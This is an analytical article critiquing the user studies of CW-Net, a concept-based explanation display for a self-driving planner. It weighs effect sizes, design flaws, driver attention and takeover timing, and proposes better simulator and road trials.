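The preprint reports an effect size of d = 1.58, which means that the two averages are 1.58 standard deviations apart, a very large difference for a study of this kind. If the ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, a randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 87 per cent of the time. The shift in the ratings themselves is less dramatic. On the scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint, the concepts moved people from fairly clear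 agreement with the driver to mild disagreement.

This probably does not measure understanding. A participant who reads that the driver believes the planner noticed the cyclist, and then sees "close to cyclist" at less than 1 per cent, can reject the driver's belief by comparing the two statements, without knowing anything about planners. She would presumably give the same answer if the researchers had made up the percentage. The generic explanation gave people no particular reason to doubt the driver.

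The result shows that people can read the display and that they give it more weight than the driver's opinion. Whether they should depends on how often the display is right, but the study counted every one of the driver's beliefs as mistaken, so someone who always disagreed with the driver would have had a perfect score without looking at the screen.

Including events in which the driver is right would fix this. Suppose the display contradicts the driver in ten events, and the driver is right in five of them because the concept classifier C has made a mistake. A person who always sides with the display gets five wrong. Someone who understands the display's weaknesses might do better by siding with the driver when they can see that a "stopped vehicle" isn't there. The preprint's design can't distinguish these two people.

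Kenny and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the correct explanation. That would have made the problem worse, because most of the answer would have been on the screen. But without that rating, the results show only that people gave up the driver's belief, not what they believed instead. The low value for the cyclist had several possible causes, such as a sensor fault or a mistake by C, and each leads to different expectations about the next cyclist.

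The answer key is also less certain for some events than for others. Investigators established what happened with the cyclist. But the test with the parked cars didn't clearly rule out the pickup zone, so a participant who still agreed with the driver about that event may have been right.

### Predicting what the car will do

The *Nature* article also covers prediction, which is closer to what a safety driver needs. The Rundown describes one online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another, on situational awareness, that analysed data from 99 people. The larger study excluded participants who failed attention checks and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. Both studies found that the concepts improved predictions, and the larger one found this for surprising events too. MIT News reports that the explanations "significantly improved"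 people's predictions of the car's behaviour in driving situations recorded in Las Vegas.

Showing speed and steering is a better comparison than showing a generic sentence, because both groups then have something specific to read. If people still predict the car better with the concepts, the benefit can't come only from having numbers on the screen.

Any improvement in participants' predictions could still come from numbers that reveal the plan. Several of CW-Net's concepts, such as STOP, SLOW and LEFT, describe the trajectory the planner has just chosen, so a participant who sees "stop 90%" can predict a stop without knowing the reason for it. This would be useful in a car because it gives the driver a moment's warning, but it is different from helping the driver understand the planner. The present speed and steering angle don't give the same warning. A fairer comparison would show the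 speed and steering the planner intends for the next few seconds, or show only the concepts that describe the surroundings.

Neither The Rundown nor MIT News reports how large the improvement was. "Significantly" normally means that chance is an unlikely explanation, and even a modest effect can meet that standard. If Kenny and colleagues split the 99 people into two equal groups, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations would be enough. A randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would then outperform a randomly chosen person who didn't about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the display made no difference. The actual effect may be much larger, but the preprint's effect of 1.58 can't be used to estimate it, because the question in that study was easier.

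Nine experts are enough to show that the display is of some use to professionals, but too few for a good comparison with novices. With groups of nine and 30, the experts would have to differ from the others by nearly 0.8 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if both groups appeared to benefit equally, experts might actually benefit much more or much less. The experts also work for the company that built the planner, so they may already know its quirks, and they know better than other people what "approaching stopped vehicle" means in Motional's data.

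### Who was driving in Las Vegas

A person drove the car during the public-road recordings, so it is unclear what counted as a correct prediction in the larger study. If participants had to say what the car in the recording did next, they were predicting what a human driver would do. CW-Net's concepts might help with that too, since it learned from a planner that imitates people, but a good score wouldn't show that people can foresee the planner's mistakes.

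If the correct answer was the trajectory that the planner would have chosen, the study measured the right thing, but in a somewhat artificial situation, because the planner's choices never affected where the car went, as in an open-loop test. Participants would see isolated proposals but not how a mistake develops, which a safety driver often has to judge.

Manual driving also let the team collect events on busy public roads without handing control to an experimental planner that had already failed to respond to a cyclist, and show everyone the same events. That is a sensible choice for a study of prediction, but it means the study can't show how people behave when the planner is in control.

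### Ordinary and surprising events

People can usually predict what a car will do without an explanation. It will keep going on a clear road and slow down behind a queue. A study of only such moments would find almost no benefit from any display, so it makes sense to look at surprising events separately.

The average accuracy across a study then depends on how many surprising events the researchers include. In an invented example, a display raises the share of surprising events that people predict correctly from 30 to 50 per cent, but slightly distracts them during ordinary events, where the share falls from 96 to 95 per cent. If half the events are surprising, average accuracy rises from 63 to 72.5 per cent. If one event in 100 is surprising, which is probably more than on a real drive, it falls from 95.3 to 94.6 per cent.

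The driver might still be better off, because failing to foresee that the car will overlook a cyclist is far more dangerous than wrongly expecting it to slow down on an empty street. The two kinds of event therefore need separate figures, and the useful figure for safety is how often people foresee a dangerous surprise. An unexpected stop for no reason is mostly a nuisance, unless someone is following closely behind.

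How researchers pick the surprising events also affects the result. The display will look informative if they search the recordings for moments when a concept value and the car's behaviour changed together. Picking events by the planner's behaviour alone, before anyone looks at the concepts, would also include the surprises for which the display shows nothing helpful.

### From a better mental model to better driving

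Kenny and colleagues say that CW-Net improves people's mental models. If so, people should predict the car better even after the display is switched off. Someone who has learned that the planner ignores cyclists can still use that knowledge, but someone who relied on reading "stop 90%" loses that help. Testing people without the display would therefore show whether they had learned how the car behaves or had only been reading the display, and such a test would be easy to add to an online study.

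Whether a better mental model leads to safer driving is another open question. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* notes that research on this link is generally lacking. The researchers trained people to have either a strong or a weak mental model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and then compared how they drove in a simulator. The same design would suit CW-Net, with the concept display included in one group's training.

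In AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), drivers took a test of how well they understood advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which help with steering, speed or braking while a person remains in charge. Their scores did not predict how they responded in a simulator, at the end of a six-month period, to unusual situations near the limits of what such systems can do. This result doesn't support the assumption that understanding helps, but it doesn't rule it out either, because AAA thinks the small sample is the likely reason for the result.

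The same study found large differences between drivers. Those who knew a lot about the systems understood them better by the last session than in the first, but those who knew little did not improve, and some of them ended up understanding less. One group with little knowledge was also highly confident. A display of concepts could help such drivers by contradicting their false beliefs, or it could add to their confidence by making the car's reasoning seem obvious. Finding out which would require a study that asks people how sure they are of each prediction.

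Taking control is easier to measure directly. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* tested an explanatory display in Level 3 driving, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when prompted. The display did not significantly shorten the time people needed for planned or unplanned takeovers, but people drove more steadily afterwards. With the display, the deviation in steering angle was 58 per cent lower and the deviation in sideways speed was 46 per cent lower.

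A display can thus improve a takeover without making it faster. That would help a driver who has to steer around something, but it would help less if she starts braking too late. The situation also differs from CW-Net's cyclist test because a Level 3 car alerts the driver to take over. The planner that failed to respond to the cyclist gave no such alert, so the driver had to decide for herself that something was wrong.

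Researchers call this a silent failure. Wang (2026) studied displays meant to help drivers of semi-automated vehicles anticipate such failures, and found brain activity that may correlate with situational awareness. If this finding holds up, researchers could track a driver's awareness without pausing the drive to ask questions. Such pauses warn drivers that something is about to happen.

### Time to read ten percentages

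In the cyclist test, the driver has little time to read an explanation. At 10 metres per second, she has about 0.7 seconds between the point where a working planner would start braking gently and the point where she has to decide whether to brake herself.

If reading and understanding one percentage takes 0.3 seconds, a list of ten takes three seconds, during which the car covers 30 metres. The list can't help her in those last moments, so it has to change what she expects well beforehand, either on an earlier run or because she checks the right value as soon as the cyclist comes into view. Meeting the same cyclist repeatedly on the test track gave the driver the best chance of benefiting from the display.

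The display also takes the driver's attention away from the road. An online study demands little mental effort, because participants can look at the probabilities without missing a real pedestrian. On the road, interpreting them leaves drivers less time to watch traffic. A road study could record how long drivers look away from the road and how quickly they respond to an unrelated task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. If drivers predict the car better but respond more slowly, the display may do more harm than good.

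A voice would let the driver keep watching the road. Speech suits a warning such as "planner not responding to cyclist" much better than it suits ten values that change several times a second. But it is hard to decide when the voice should speak, because CW-Net raises many false alarms. If it warns at every doubtful value, the driver will soon stop listening, but if it waits for a clear discrepancy, the warning may come too late.

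Different people also want different amounts of detail. *Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes explanations that adapt to the user's expertise and the situation, and uses a language model to put them into words. Its framework draws on observations in instrumented vehicles and interviews after the drives. A passenger might hear one sentence, while an engineer could ask follow-up questions once the car has stopped.

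Such a conversation would probably be most useful after an event, when there is time for it. An engineer might ask, for example, whether the car would have stopped without the traffic cone. To answer properly, the software has to delete the cone from the recording and run the planner again. An answer that a language model generates from the video or the concept values alone is only a guess, but its fluency may well make it more convincing than a bare percentage.

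### When the display is wrong

A wrong explanation can do damage if people accept it too readily. The 120-person study found that participants readily believed the display, which isn't always desirable because most of CW-Net's "yes" answers are false alarms.

How much a single reading should change a driver's mind can be worked out roughly. Say she is 95 per cent sure that the planner takes cyclists into account, and then sees a low value for "close to cyclist" with a cyclist in view. If C recognised cyclists as often as it recognises the average concept, it would miss 23 per cent of them even with a sound planner. Assume that with a planner that ignores cyclists the value would be low 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should then fall to

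(0.95 × 0.23) / (0.95 × 0.23 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 82 per cent.

A second low reading should lower the driver's confidence that the planner takes cyclists into account to 53 per cent, and a third to 21 per cent, if the readings are independent. Readings from repeated encounters with the same cyclist should lower it less. Losing all confidence after one low reading would be an overreaction, but slowing down would still be wise, because an 18 per cent chance that the planner ignores cyclists is far too high.

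The actual test was different because C had almost never recognised cyclists in the validation data. Someone who knew only this would have expected a low value whatever the planner was doing, and should have learned very little from seeing one. The driver's suspicion turned out to be right because C and the planner were failing to recognise cyclists for the same reason, which nobody knew until the investigation.

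Researchers could compare people's judgments with this kind of calculation. They could tell participants how often each concept is wrong, show them both correct and incorrect readings, and check whether their confidence changes by about the calculated amount. None of the published accounts of CW-Net's studies mentions deliberately incorrect explanations, so it is unclear how well people would notice them.

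*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* found that its display raised trust and perceived safety in every phase of the task, with effects above 1.4 standard deviations. It suggests that such displays may work by helping people trust the car to the right degree. Higher trust alone isn't evidence of that, because an attractive screen could just as well raise trust in every phase. For CW-Net, the driver's added caution near the cyclist is better evidence than any rise in trust would be, because it matched a real fault. But she was only one driver, and a good study would also check that people don't become equally cautious around hazards the planner handles well.

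### The missing driving study

The Rundown points out that the tests covered a limited range of scenarios and do not establish whether CW-Net reduces crashes. If a crash happened once in 10,000 encounters with a hazard and the display halved that rate, a trial on the road would need roughly 470,000 encounters with the display and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

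A simulator makes this practical to test, because researchers can make the planner fail as often as they like. If 20 per cent of drivers normally reacted too late and the display reduced this to 10 per cent, about 200 drivers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Drivers would need to face some hazards that the planner handles and some that it doesn't, so that they can't do well by taking over every time. The display should also make its usual mistakes. Researchers could then count late and unnecessary takeovers, and check whether any benefit remains when drivers have to watch the road and the screen at once.

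Such a study should compare CW-Net with a simpler display rather than with no display. In the cyclist event, a line showing the planned path over an image of the road would have run straight through the cyclist. A driver could understand that at a glance, without concept labels. The line wouldn't show why the planner chose that path, but a driver 25 metres from a cyclist doesn't need to know the reason.
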